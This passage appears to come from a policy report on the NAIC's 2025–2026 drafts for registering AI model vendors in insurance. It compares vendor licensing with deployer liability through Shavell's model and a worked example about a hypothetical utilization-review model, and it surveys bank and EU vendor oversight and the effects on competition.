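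A state could go further and require Cedar to file the model itself. Reasons included complaints, a high potential for harm, a method that was new or hard to understand, and weaknesses in Cedar's governance. The department could then examine the model's accuracy, fairness and fitness for purpose, and approve it, with or without conditions, or disapprove it. A state could also bar insurers from using a model if the vendor refused access.

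This registration was in effect a license, much like the "certificate of registration" that Texas requires of utilization review firms. Cedar could not do the work until a regulator had judged its application. The optional filing went further than most earlier licenses for intermediaries, including Maryland's certificate for review firms, because it let a department test whether the model gave accurate results.

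But the drafters had not written the standards that vendors' governance programs would have to meet. Maryland's insurance department commented that the drafters had not explained how or why a state could revoke a registration, or what would happen if an insurer used an unregistered vendor. Maryland's 1988 law on review firms had covered both issues.

### Who would not have to register

The group adopted its working definitions in September 2025. A "third party" is an organization, other than a government body or a "licensee", that provides an insurer with data, models or their outputs. Licensees include insurers, insurance agents, TPAs and similar organizations that need a state's permission to do insurance work and are subject to examination. Lapham said that licensees already had roles defined in state law and requirements to meet.

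This exemption keeps a company from answering to the same department twice, but it assumes that the existing license covers the model. If Elm Claims, Alder's licensed TPA, built its own software for refusing claims, it would not have to register the software. The insurance department can examine Elm's records, but TPA laws set no standard for testing software. If Alder bought identical software from an unlicensed company, that company would have had to register under the December draft and describe how it tested the product.

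Birch Review, which holds a utilization review license, would probably be a licensee too. The definition of a third party would also not cover Cedar in Dunn's case, because it is limited to companies that engage "with an insurer", and Cedar sells its scores to Birch. The definition's list of functions leaves out utilization review, although the rest of the December draft includes it. A regulator might have argued that Cedar provided outputs to Alder through Birch, but the text did not make this clear.

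The NAIC's consumer representatives, who speak for the public in its proceedings, suggested requiring every vendor that does business with a licensee to register, whatever the insurer used its product for. They argued that a vendor may not know how a customer will use its model, and that the insurer may not know either when it signs the contract. The change would have helped, since Birch is probably a licensee and Cedar would therefore have had to register.

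Insurers wanted a narrower scope. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association proposed limiting "model" to AI systems that generate original outputs or recommendations, excluding business rules and traditional statistical methods. That would probably have left out PxDx, the Cigna system that matched treatments against lists of acceptable diagnoses. AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, wanted to exempt general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, because their makers would probably refuse to register and health plans would lose access to them.

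### Authority over vendors

Twenty-three parties commented on the December draft. Many were trade associations, whose letters the NAIC published together, beginning with the American Council of Life Insurers' *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026). Opponents warned that compulsory registration would reduce innovation and competition, and they questioned whether states could impose it.

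ACLI said it knew of nothing in any state's insurance code that would allow a new registration system for vendors. AHIP asked whether the framework would be a statute or a regulation and how states would enforce it. The Committee of Annuity Insurers asked whether regulators planned a model law, a regulation or a bulletin. Even LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a vendor that supported a national registration system, said officials in several states read their laws as not allowing a vendor to file documents directly with the insurance department. It wanted the NAIC to propose uniform statutory language.

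The drafters had conceded in the text that states would have "limited regulatory jurisdiction" over vendors. The states' main sanction was to disallow a model, which affects the vendor through the insurers that use it. At the October meeting, Scott Harrison of the American InsurTech Council, whose members include technology startups, had asked whether states could already reject models used to price property and casualty insurance. Lapham said they could, and that the framework was meant to help regulators get information for those reviews more efficiently.

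The objection is therefore strong if a state wants to fine Cedar or order it to change its model. It is weaker if the state tells Alder not to use the model, because Alder holds an insurance license and must obey the state's insurance laws. The state would still need a legal ground for that order. For car insurance rates, it can usually rely on its power to review them. For claims and utilization review, it would have to use laws against unfair practices or specific AI rules like those in Texas and California, or pass a new statute.

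Commenters also disagreed about who should be liable if a vendor did not comply. The annuity insurers expected that an insurer that had made reasonable efforts to follow its own purchasing procedures would not be liable for a vendor's failure to register. Maryland's department wanted the framework to state that an insurer could face sanctions if its vendor was late with information or the annual attestation. Maryland's approach would put more pressure on vendors, but a small insurer might have little influence over a vendor with hundreds of customers.

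Erica Everson of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute thought that regulators needed more authority. She said that when consumers complained about how insurers valued their car claims, regulators had replied that they had no legislative mandate to investigate. She also doubted that vendors were as independent of insurers as others in the debate assumed, saying that insurers had given vendors $500,000 to $600,000 at a time to develop special claims software.

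### Keeping models confidential

Vendors did not want competitors to see their models. Laura Panesso of ISO, part of the data company Verisk, told the group that developing a model can take months or years, and that publishing it through a state filing could damage the vendor's business. AHIP pointed out that the laws that protect examination documents cover insurers but not vendors, and that filings with insurance departments are public records in most states.

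The December draft offered vendors the same confidentiality protection that insurers receive, which would not have been enough in states where insurers' filings are public. ISO therefore wanted vendors to have at least that much protection, even where state law did not explicitly provide it.

The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) worried that plaintiffs could subpoena documents and that competitors could reverse-engineer a model from a vendor's disclosures. Access to those documents might help someone like Dunn. A rule like the one that keeps TPAs' files out of private lawsuits would help the regulator but not her case.

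Federal law was also a problem for some vendors. MIB, a consumer reporting agency that supplies information for life insurance underwriting, said that the Fair Credit Reporting Act allows it to release consumer reports only for permitted purposes, so a state demanding broad access could push it to break the law. The act also requires consumer reporting agencies to take reasonable steps to make their reports as accurate as possible, and generally to investigate disputed items within 30 days. MIB wanted an exemption on these grounds. Its argument is persuasive for the data in a consumer report, but does not apply to a company like Cedar, whose product is a prediction.

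### Different answers in different states

State-by-state registration could have produced a great deal of duplication. ISO noted that more than 800 insurance technology companies had attended a conference in Las Vegas in 2025, and calculated that if each registered in all 54 US jurisdictions, there would be more than 43,000 registrations. Conference attendance is only a rough guide to how many companies would have had to register, but vendors would have submitted much the same documents dozens of times, and small insurance departments would have had to read them.

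The larger difficulty is that departments could reach different conclusions. AHIP asked what would happen if one department wanted a change to a model and the others did not, or if the vendor refused to make a version for one state. The annuity insurers warned that different versions could give inconsistent results. Some variation is unavoidable because states have different laws. Stolyarov's example of traffic violations shows that a single national version can be wrong in some states.

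In their comments, ISO and the annuity insurers proposed that once a vendor registers in one state, other states accept that registration. The annuity insurers also suggested a central body modeled on the Interstate Compact, through which 46 states use common standards to review insurance products. The consumer representatives disagreed with the insurers about who should register, but they also wanted a single national database. They proposed giving each vendor one identifier across all states so that regulators could share what they learned.

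Maryland's officials also foresaw duplication within a single department. A vendor might file its model with the state, and an insurer using the model might then file it again with its rates. The officials wrote that the burden could become unmanageable if the department had to review the model in full both times.

### Could insurers rely on a registration?

Insurers asked what they would gain if a state approved a vendor. The annuity insurers wanted to rely on the approval and save the cost of their own checks. AHIP proposed letting insurers use approved vendors without further review, while regulators would look more closely at insurers that used unapproved ones. ACLI proposed voluntary registration, with each insurer deciding how far to adjust its checks on a registered vendor.

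Their complaint has some merit. If Alder must test Cedar's model anyway, registration adds a fee or a delay without saving Alder any work. A department could also penalize an insurer for using a model that the department itself had approved.

But the regulators refused, with good reason, to release insurers from their duties. To register Cedar, the department would mainly have reviewed its written procedures. Suppose Cedar trained its model on patients with an average age of 70, and most of Alder's members are under 50. Even if Cedar tested the model carefully and kept excellent records, the model could give poor results for Alder's members. Alder, unlike the department, has the claims data needed to detect this. If Alder could stop testing once Cedar had registered, the poor results might go unnoticed.

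The Blue Cross association asked for less. It accepted that insurers should remain accountable, but wanted vendors to give them standardized model descriptions and tell them when a regulator had raised a concern. Without such notice, Alder could keep using a model that another state had already questioned. Neither draft requires vendors to pass on these concerns.

### The retreat to a voluntary registry

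At the February 26 meeting recorded in the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026), Crockett said the group did not intend to disturb the marketplace. Industry speakers wanted the framework to cover fewer functions. Caleb Huntington of Massachusetts said twice that the discussion seemed to be more about property and casualty insurance than health insurance, especially utilization review. Lapham agreed that regulators had heightened concerns about the use of these tools in utilization review.

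Eric Ellsworth, a consumer advocate, told the same meeting that narrowing the framework so early would be a mistake, because risks can appear in uses nobody had thought dangerous. He considered mandatory registration a small burden, comparable to the forms companies already fill out for new clients.

On March 23 the group nevertheless agreed to start with pricing and underwriting, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Two days later Lapham told the parent committee that "registry" described the plan better than "registration", according to minutes in the NAIC's *2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026). In *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026), the law firm Foley & Lardner still expected significant registration and review requirements, though perhaps with narrower triggers. The group discussed the framework in closed sessions on April 9 and June 29, and released a new draft on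 July 8.

The NAIC's draft *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026) limits its first phase to property and casualty insurance and encourages vendors to register voluntarily in a single registry run by the NAIC.

| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Compulsory before insurers use the model or data | Voluntary |
| Kinds of insurance | All | Property and casualty |
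| Functions | Pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization review, marketing, fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Approval of the vendor's governance | Needed before registration | No approval stage |
| Information on customers | States where insurers use the model | Names of the insurers that bought it |
| Annual attestation | Governance program is effective and lawful | Governance program is effective, and the models and data comply with each state's laws |
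| Filing of models | If the state asks | With the insurer's filing or separately, as the regulator asks |
| Power to stop a model's use | If it fails review or the vendor refuses access | If the vendor withholds information |

*Compiled from the two NAIC drafts.*

The July draft adopts several of the commenters' suggestions. The single registry removes most of the duplicate paperwork. A model can be included in the insurer's filing or filed separately, which partly answers Maryland's question about double reviews. Wanchin Chou of Connecticut had doubted that a chief executive would be qualified to vouch for a model, and the July draft requires an attestation from a senior leader with relevant technical expertise.

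The confidentiality rules also changed so that the NAIC will pass information a vendor marks as confidential only to states with legal authority to keep it secret. States that lack this authority may have to pass new laws. Until they do, their regulators could learn little more about a vendor that registers but marks most of its documents as confidential than about one that never registered.

### What regulators could still do

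The most important power left in the July draft resembles Colorado's threat. If a vendor fails to give a regulator information about its data or model, the regulator may bar insurers from using that vendor to price or underwrite any property and casualty policy in the state. The text does not limit this power to registered vendors, so a vendor could not escape it by staying out of the registry.

Suppose Cedar also sells home insurers a score for the condition of a customer's roof, based on aerial photographs. Colorado asks which features lower the score, and Cedar refuses to explain. The December draft would have required Cedar to register and agree to answer such questions before offering the score in Colorado. The July draft lets Cedar start selling at once and lets the state act if Cedar does not answer. If Cedar answers fully but the score turns out to be inaccurate, the July draft gives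 the state no separate power to disapprove it. The state would have to use its existing authority over the insurer's rates and underwriting, and that authority varies by state.

A ban would also affect insurers that had done nothing wrong. If twelve insurers used Cedar's score, all twelve would have to replace it and perhaps refile their rates. APCIA warned that insurers might have to abandon models they had spent heavily on, or rebuild them with other data. A regulator might therefore hesitate to ban a widely used product, just as a commissioner might hesitate to revoke a large TPA's license. Colorado's threat of a ban did work, but it involved only one vendor, which gave way before the state had to carry out the ban.

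The list of each vendor's customers improves on the December draft. If Cedar registered and named twelve home insurers as customers, an official who found a fault through one of them would know which others to ask. The registry could also reveal the shared dependence on one model that Imsirovic warned about.

This works only if vendors join, and the July draft gives them few reasons to. A registered vendor must commit to answering regulators within set times, update its documents each year and report material changes. One of its leaders must also attest that its models and data comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them. The company in Stolyarov's example would have had to know which traffic violations Nevada lets insurers count. Supporters of voluntary registration had imagined that insurers could cut back their own checks on registered vendors, but the July draft does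 not provide for this. Vendors that already cooperate with regulators may join because insurers ask them to. Companies like the vendor that refused to answer Colorado, which regulators most need to know about, would have the least reason to register.

For now, the change of scope matters most to patients, because the July draft does not cover health insurance and so would not affect Cedar's sales to Birch. Lapham said in October 2025 that the focus for major medical insurers was likely to be utilization management and prior authorization. According to its text, the July draft is the first phase of a broader framework, but it sets no date for a health phase.

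### Where the proposal stands

The public had until August 5 to comment on the July draft. On August 12 the working group heard from people who had sent written comments, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), which records no vote on the framework. In mid-October the group's NAIC web page still showed the July draft as the version under discussion, with the next public meeting set for November 16 in Dallas.

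The NAIC's approval would not by itself require any vendor to register or any state to use the power to ban a model. The July draft does not settle whether the NAIC will turn the framework into a model law, a question the annuity insurers had raised. The American InsurTech Council expected a model law to take years. A state that wanted to act sooner could follow Colorado's example and tell its insurers to stop using a vendor that will not answer, if its laws allow it.

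## Licensing AI vendors compared with deployer liability

The July draft would give a state little power over an AI vendor except to tell insurers to stop using it. A legislature could instead license vendors, or it could leave them unlicensed and rely on deployer liability, expecting that insurers who pay for bad decisions will demand better models.

### Shavell's test

The standard economic comparison of the two methods is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), which weighs lawsuits after an accident against safety rules set beforehand. Shavell argued that the better method depends on whether firms or officials know more about the danger, whether firms could pay for all the harm they might do, how likely firms are to escape a suit, and what each method costs to run.

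He put part of the argument in mathematical form in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A firm spends an amount x on care, which lowers p(x), the probability of an accident. An accident does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes

x + p(x) × h

A firm that faces only lawsuits also considers q, the chance that a victim sues, and y, the most the firm can pay. It minimizes

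x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the two amounts. If every victim sues and the firm can pay in full, the two expressions are identical and the firm takes the right amount of care. If one victim in a hundred sues, the firm behaves as though the harm were a hundredth of its real size.

In Shavell's model, a regulator can require care directly but cannot see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Regulation still works better than liability if firms are unlikely enough to be sued (low q) or have few enough assets (low y), or if they are so similar that one standard fits them all. In most other cases it is best to use both, because the regulator can set a lower standard and leave liability to lead the most dangerous firms to take more care than the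 standard requires.

### Applying the test to AI vendors

The test leans toward liability on knowledge, because Cedar AI knows how it built its model, Alder Health knows its members and their claims, and an insurance department starts out knowing less than either. If the department capped wrong refusals at 2 percent for every model, the cap might be too strict for a model that judges requests for knee braces and too loose for one that judges stroke rehabilitation. Shavell also considered a regulator who knows something about the risk that firms do not. A department could have such knowledge if it collected appeal results from every insurer that used Cedar, but few departments know which insurers those are.

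Ability to pay favors deployer liability, because Alder has to keep reserves and a start-up like Cedar may own little besides its software. However, a legal limit on damages has the same effect as a lack of assets. Suppose Ellen Dunn's three weeks of rehabilitation would have cost $30,000, and she loses $80,000 in earnings by going without them. Since ERISA lets her recover only the price of the stay, y is $30,000 however large Alder's reserves are.

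The strongest argument for regulation is that firms that cause harm may never be sued. Maryland patients challenge only about one in ten of their insurers' refusals, even though the insurers' own appeal process is free and much easier than going to court.

Liability is cheaper to run than licensing when harm is rare, because courts have to act only when somebody sues, while a licensing office has to process every vendor, careful or not. But a lawsuit over an algorithm is expensive, and the families suing UnitedHealth needed more than two years to get its records. A vendor's model also makes similar decisions for many insurers, so one licensing examination can cover many patients.

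Shavell thought societies were broadly right to regulate serious health hazards directly and leave ordinary accidents mainly to the courts. Treatment review looks more like the health hazards, because few patients sue and the law caps what most of them can win.

### Cedar's choice under liability alone

An example with invented numbers shows how much the low chance of recovery matters. Suppose Cedar now sells its model directly to 20 insurers, including Alder, for $1.5 million a year each. The model largely determines 1 million decisions a year. In 2 percent of them an insurer wrongly refuses care, and each refusal costs the patient $2,000. These refusals cost 20,000 patients a total of $40 million. Only 1 percent of those patients, or 200 people, recover their $2,000, so liability costs $400,000 a year.

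Cedar could halve the errors by spending $3 million a year on better data and more checks by doctors. Under deployer liability, the insurers owe the damages. If their contracts let them pass the whole cost to Cedar, Cedar has the strongest possible reason to reduce the errors.

| Each year | Cedar leaves the model alone | Cedar pays for the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 20,000 | 10,000 |
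| Harm to patients | $40 million | $20 million |
| Damages | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of the fix | None | $3 million |
| Cedar's total cost | $400,000 | $3.2 million |

The fix would spare patients $20 million of harm, but it would save Cedar only $200,000, so Cedar would not buy it. The insurers would not buy it either if they bore the damages themselves, because it would save each of them about $10,000 a year.

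Liability would change Cedar's decision if 15 percent of the harmed patients recovered their losses, since 15 percent of $20 million is $3 million. Courts could get the same result with 1 percent recovering if they awarded each successful patient $30,000, fifteen times her loss, but ERISA does not allow such awards.

The insurers' incentives are even worse if the $2,000 is the price of the treatment they refused. They then keep $39.6 million a year that they owe, and the fix would cost them $19.8 million in extra claims. Shavell's model leaves out this gain because nobody in it gains from an accident. Insurers have other reasons to avoid wrong refusals, such as complaints from the employers that buy their coverage, but the threat of lawsuits adds very little.

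### What a license would have to do

Now suppose that vendors need a license, and that a licensed model may lead to wrong refusals in no more than 1 percent of decisions. Let d be the chance in any year that the department catches Cedar breaking the rule. Let F be the penalty, either a fine or the profit that Cedar loses along with its license. If Cedar leaves the model alone, it expects to pay $400,000 plus d × F. If it buys the fix, it pays $3.2 million. The fix is the cheaper choice when

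d × F > $2.8 million

| Penalty | Chance of detection above which Cedar buys the fix |
|---|---|
| $5.6 million | 50% |
| $14 million | 20% |
| $28 million | 10% |
| $56 million | 5% |

A department can make up for rare inspections by raising the penalty, but only up to what the firm can pay. A start-up worth $5 million can lose no more than $5 million, so the department would have to catch it 56 percent of the time to deter it. Shavell's point about firms that cannot pay damages therefore applies to fines too.

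If the department never inspects and has no other way to learn of the fault, d is zero, so d × F is zero however large the penalty. Cedar doesn't fix the model and pays $400,000, as before. The license fee makes no difference because Cedar pays it either way. Shavell did not face this problem because he assumed that a firm must meet the standard before it can operate. A department could come closer to that by testing the model before issuing the license. But the fix costs $3 million every year, so Cedar could pay for it until the license arrived and then stop.

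Liability hardly changes the calculation. If no patient ever recovered anything, d × F would have to exceed $3 million instead of $2.8 million. Shavell found that regulation alone does as well as regulation and liability together when the chance of suit is low enough, and this example comes close to that case.

Examiners must also be able to tell a good model from a bad one. Suppose they draw 2,000 of the decisions at random and pay independent doctors $150 per file to judge them, or $300,000 in total. On average they would find 40 wrong refusals if Cedar had left the model alone and 20 if it had bought the fix. If the department fails any vendor with 30 or more, it will catch the faulty model about 95 percent of the time and wrongly fail the repaired one about 2 percent of the time. With a $14 million penalty, the department would need to examine Cedar in slightly more than one year in five,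 at an average cost of about $65,000 a year.

In a cheaper examination of 200 files, a department would find an average of four errors in the faulty model and two in the repaired one. If it failed vendors with three or more errors, it would fail the faulty model about three-quarters of the time, but also the repaired one about a third of the time. Careful vendors would lose their licenses by chance, and Cedar would have much less reason to pay for the fix.

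### The case for licensing vendors

Under deployer liability, each of Cedar's 20 insurers has to check the same model. If each reviewed 2,000 files, they would spend a total of $6 million, compared with $300,000 for one examination of Cedar. Most would probably review far fewer and miss the fault. Under licensing, an insurer would still need to check how the model worked for its own members, but it could start from a tested product.

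A license would also let a regulator stop a bad model for every client at once, while a court order against Alder leaves the other 19 insurers free to keep using it. But a state's order applies only within its borders, so only a federal license, or one that states recognized jointly, could take the model off the market nationally. Regulators would also get records more easily, because a vendor that refused to hand them over would risk its license. Colorado had to threaten a vendor's customers to get the vendor's records.

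*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) makes a detailed academic case for licenses. Under its proposal, a high-risk AI system would be unlawful until its vendor proved that it met requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. A summary of the vendor's justification would be public, so Dunn could read why a regulator had thought Cedar's model fit to use.

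Appropriateness would let a regulator license one use of a system and forbid another. Malgieri and Pasquale cite a study of people who searched for Parkinson's disease on Bing, in which software found tremors in their mouse movements that no human would notice. A regulator could license doctors to use such a system for early diagnosis and refuse a license to a company that wanted to use it to discriminate against those people. Similarly, Cedar might get a license to approve requests quickly but not to pick out requests for refusal.

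They give two main reasons for acting before harm occurs. Companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business, as Cedar does in the example. Late bans can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. When Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, an AI companion app, in 2023, some users who had come to depend on it were distressed. A regulator who found a fault in Cedar's model after 20 insurers had built their claims departments around it would similarly have to choose between leaving the model in use and disrupting claims.

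Malgieri and Pasquale drew on Saule Omarova's 2012 argument for mandatory approval of complex financial products, Andrew Tutt's 2017 proposal for an "FDA for algorithms," and the German Data Ethics Commission's call for licensing high-risk algorithmic systems. As a funding model, they point to the fees that drug companies pay toward the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. They would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, such as systems that affect more than 1 million people, and extend the rules gradually. They would not exempt small vendors altogether, since a start-up that scores students could do a lot of damage.

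They acknowledge that somebody still has to work out the grounds for denying a license and the resources a licensing agency would need. Both would determine how often the agency catches a bad model.

### Objections and replies

The American Council of Life Insurers questioned whether insurance departments have the staff and expertise to approve vendors without causing bottlenecks. The Daily Record (2026) similarly reported in June that the speed of AI was proving a challenge for bank regulators, citing three unnamed people.

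A department can avoid part of this problem by testing decisions instead of software. The 2,000-file examination needs doctors more than programmers, and states already use independent doctors for external reviews. Vendors' fees could cover the cost. This approach works only where doctors mostly agree. If two careful doctors would disagree about one file in twenty, an examiner cannot reliably hold a vendor to one error in a hundred. Departments could test decisions on imaging requests fairly well this way, but psychiatric stays would be harder.

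Critics also point out that vendors update some models every week, so a regulator's approval may be out of date before it arrives. AHIP asked how long approvals would take and warned that a long wait could hamper insurers. Instead of approving each version, a regulator could approve a test that each version must pass. Cedar would run every update on a set of past cases that independent doctors had judged, and could release the update if its error rate stayed under the limit. Similarly, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve planned changes to medical devices in advance since 2022. The regulator would have to keep its test cases secret and replace them regularly, or vendors could tune their models to pass.

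Testing Cedar's updates would not catch an insurer that raised the score needed for automatic approval, however, as EviCore could.

Insurers might also treat a license as a guarantee. A statute can keep the insurer responsible, as the NAIC's drafters intended for registration, but a small insurer with a tight budget could still test less. The department could reduce this risk by publishing exactly what it had tested, such as 2,000 decisions about patients over 65.

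AHIP also asked whether an approved vendor would become accountable for complying with insurance law. If nobody answered that question, Alder could blame Cedar, Cedar could point to its license, and the department would be reluctant to admit that it had approved a bad model. Laws on third-party administrators have dealt with this problem for decades by licensing the administrator and keeping the insurer responsible for the administrator's acts. A vendor license could work the same way, and Dunn would then keep every claim she has now.

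Malgieri and Pasquale expect vendors in the United States to object that a license requirement restricts free speech. They reply that an Illinois court applied only a moderately strict test when Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, made a similar argument against a state privacy law.

ERISA is probably the greater obstacle for a state. If courts applied *NGS American* to vendors, a state could not inspect their work for self-funded plans, and a license without inspections would not change Cedar's choice. Congress would then have to create the license or allow states to enforce their own.

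### Joint liability

A legislature could make Alder and Cedar jointly liable. A patient could then collect her whole loss from either, and the two would divide the cost. This would help her if one of them went bankrupt, or if she could not prove whether the model or the reviewer made the mistake. Her lawyer could also demand records from Cedar as a defendant.

But joint liability does not give patients who would never have sued a reason to sue. If 200 people still recover $2,000 each, the total remains $400,000, because each patient can recover the same loss only once. Cedar would buy the fix only if joint liability raised the share of patients who recovered from 1 percent to 15 percent. Contracts could also move the cost back to the insurers unless the law prevented it, as Colorado's 2026 act partly does for discrimination claims.

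Europe has considered making such suits easier to win. Malgieri and Pasquale noted in 2023 that the European Parliament was discussing a rule that would presume the user of an AI system to be at fault unless it proved otherwise. The European Commission withdrew the underlying proposal in 2025. A separate EU directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defects. It might help a patient whose condition worsened because of a faulty score, but not one whose only harm was a bill.

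### Licensing only the company that issues the decision

States could instead license only the company that issues the decision, as many already do with utilization review firms. Birch Review would need a license and Cedar would not. States would not need a new agency, and Birch could not blame the model for its own refusals. The department could run the 2,000-file examination on Birch's decisions without seeing Cedar's software.

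Suppose Birch makes 200,000 decisions a year with Cedar's model, and other firms use it to make 800,000. If an examination of Birch exposes a fault in the model, Birch can demand a fix or find another vendor, but the other firms may go on using the faulty model. The department could solve much of this problem by requiring license holders to name their vendors and warning them all when it finds a fault. That would cost far less than licensing every vendor.

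This approach works less well if the company that issues the decision does little more than sign it. Cedar, for example, could call its score a recommendation even if physicians almost always follow it. A state could borrow the EU Court of Justice's test for credit scores and require a license from any vendor whose clients follow its scores, say, 95 percent of the time. The state could calculate that rate from the clients' records.

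### Examining vendors without licensing them

US bank regulators can already examine companies that they do not license, under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. The act covers services that a bank has somebody else perform "by contract or otherwise", which might include the work of a subcontractor in Cedar's position. The NAIC's working definition covers only companies that deal with an insurer. Until 1978, a bank had to give its regulator satisfactory assurances that the outside company would submit to examination. Since then it has only had to report the relationship.

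Regulators can also issue regulations and orders to carry out the act. Their enforcement powers are clearest over service companies that banks own, because the act puts those companies under the same enforcement provisions as the banks.

The agencies share the work and coordinate through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). Under guidance in FFIEC's *Frequency of Examinations*, they examined a technology provider jointly, or one agency did so for the others, with at least one interim review between full examinations. Under FFIEC's *Administrative Guidelines* (2012), examiners were to rank providers by the risk they posed to client banks and visit the riskiest more often. An insurance regulator could allocate its limited budget in the same way by ranking vendors such as Cedar by the number of patients they affect.

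Banks want more of this supervision. *Banks Urge OCC to Increase Scrutiny of Core Service Providers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in January 2026 they urged the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, to look harder at the companies that supply their core software. The Consumer Bankers Association (2026) named the act as a tool for dealing with vendors directly. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in September bank and credit union regulators proposed more oversight of these companies, saying the companies sometimes give banks little transparency.

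Insurers' trade groups, by contrast, resisted the NAIC's plan to register vendors. Part of the reason may be that the banks were asking regulators to examine powerful suppliers, while the insurers feared that small ones would leave. The plan would also have barred insurers from using unregistered vendors, whereas the bank act creates no barrier to entry for vendors.

Bank regulators do not publish their examination reports, and many banks cannot see reports on companies they might hire. Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) explained that the OCC had asked for comments on whether to share parts of these reports with more banks. With wider sharing, a vendor would lose more from a bad result, even without a fine. If 20 insurers read that Cedar's model made twice as many errors as it should, and enough of them left to cost Cedar $14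 million in profit, Cedar would have as much reason to buy the fix as if it had lost a license worth that much.

*Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026) reported that another federal regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, was in early talks with bank trade groups about a body to certify technology providers that passed voluntary checks. Vendors trying to hide faults would have little reason to volunteer for these checks.

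The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. European supervisors designate the technology companies on which the financial sector most depends, and one supervisor acts as lead overseer of each company for the whole EU. They designated the first 19 companies in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

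The lead overseer can demand documents and inspect premises. If a company refuses, the overseer can charge it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For Cedar, with $30 million in annual revenue, the maximum is about $820 a day, or $150,000 in all. The overseer's recommendations do not bind the company, but national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or stop using its service. Such an order would hurt Cedar more than the charges would, and, like the most damaging sanction in the NAIC's July draft, it would affect Cedar through its customers.

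DORA is unlikely to help in a case like Dunn's, since a vendor with 20 clients would probably be too small for supervisors to designate. The law also focuses on outages, cyberattacks and dependence on a few suppliers, so a model that runs without interruption and wrongly refuses rehabilitation would give the overseer little reason to act. American bank examiners also concentrate on technology. They use an information technology rating system to decide how often and how extensively to examine vendors, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

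An insurance regulator with similar powers would also have to review the decisions themselves, as in the 2,000-file test. It would need authority to order changes or publish the results, because Cedar could otherwise fail the test without consequences. For self-funded plans, Congress would have to give those powers to the Labor Department, which already enforces ERISA against the companies that run those plans.

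## What licensing AI vendors risks for competition

Supervising Cedar AI directly, whether by license or by examination, costs Cedar money. Small vendors have fewer customers to spread that cost over than large ones do, so a rule meant to make models safer could also leave insurers with fewer models to choose from.

### A cost that does not grow with sales

Suppose a license costs every vendor $300,000 a year, the price of a 2,000-file examination by independent doctors.

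| Vendor's annual revenue | License cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 30% |
| $30 million (Cedar) | 1% |
| $200 million | 0.15% |

To recover a $300,000 licensing cost, a vendor with four customers paying $250,000 each would have to charge each of them $75,000 more. A vendor with 200 customers paying $1 million each would need only $1,500 more from each, so the small vendor's customers would have a strong reason to switch.

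The license also sets a minimum size for staying in business. If C is the annual cost of the license and m is the share of revenue that a vendor keeps after its other costs, the vendor breaks even only when its revenue reaches

C / m

With m at 20 percent, break-even sales are $300,000 / 0.20, or $1.5 million a year. A start-up with lower sales would lose money every year until it grew or its investors stopped funding it.

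The cost is fixed partly for statistical reasons. To tell a 2 percent error rate from a 1 percent rate, doctors must read about as many sampled files for a vendor that scored 40,000 requests as for one that scored 4 million.

The benefit to patients, by contrast, grows with the vendor's size. Cedar earns about $30 a decision. At that price, a vendor with $1 million in revenue decides about 33,000 requests a year. If 2 percent of them end in wrong refusals that cost patients $2,000 each, the harm is about $1.3 million a year. For the vendor with $200 million in revenue, it is about $267 million. An examination that led each vendor to halve its errors would spare patients about $670,000 a year at the small vendor and $133 million at the large one.

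If licensing drives out a small vendor that cannot afford to measure how often its model wrongly refuses rehabilitation, patients like Ellen Dunn are probably better off. If it drives out a vendor that cannot afford to send the same documents to twenty states, it only reduces choice. The NAIC's consumer representatives made the first point when they opposed any exemption for small companies. They argued that regulation can push young companies to adopt good practices sooner, which improves their products.

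### Who made the argument to the NAIC

The American InsurTech Council warned most strongly about competition, arguing in its letter on the NAIC's December 2025 draft that fixed costs would push small vendors out of insurance and leave a few "too big to fail" suppliers. The NAIC published the letter alongside comments from the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI). The InsurTech Council represents more than 120 start-ups and developers, which would pay those costs, as well as established insurers that buy from them. Its co-founder Scott Harrison had already said, in ThinkAdvisor's *What If Life and Annuity Issuers Use Vendors With Bad AIs* (2025), that the council's sponsors wanted rules that could adapt to rapid change.

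The National Alliance of Life Companies, which represents smaller life and health insurers, predicted the same consolidation. Harrison also runs that association, so the two letters are closer to one opinion than to two. The alliance's members have a direct interest because they buy most of their technology and could not build it themselves. The alliance cited a list of 50 promising insurance start-ups, nearly three-quarters of them founded since the start of the decade. The list shows how much the market depends on young companies, but not how many of them a license would drive away.

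ACLI, whose members hold 94 percent of the life industry's assets, argued that small insurers would have the least power to persuade vendors to register. APCIA, the property and casualty insurers' association, expected the remaining vendors to be specialists in US insurance and to charge significantly more. Both associations had reason to stress the risk to competition, because insurers want a wide choice of cheap suppliers and no new duties of their own. None of the four letters included an estimate of what compliance would cost.

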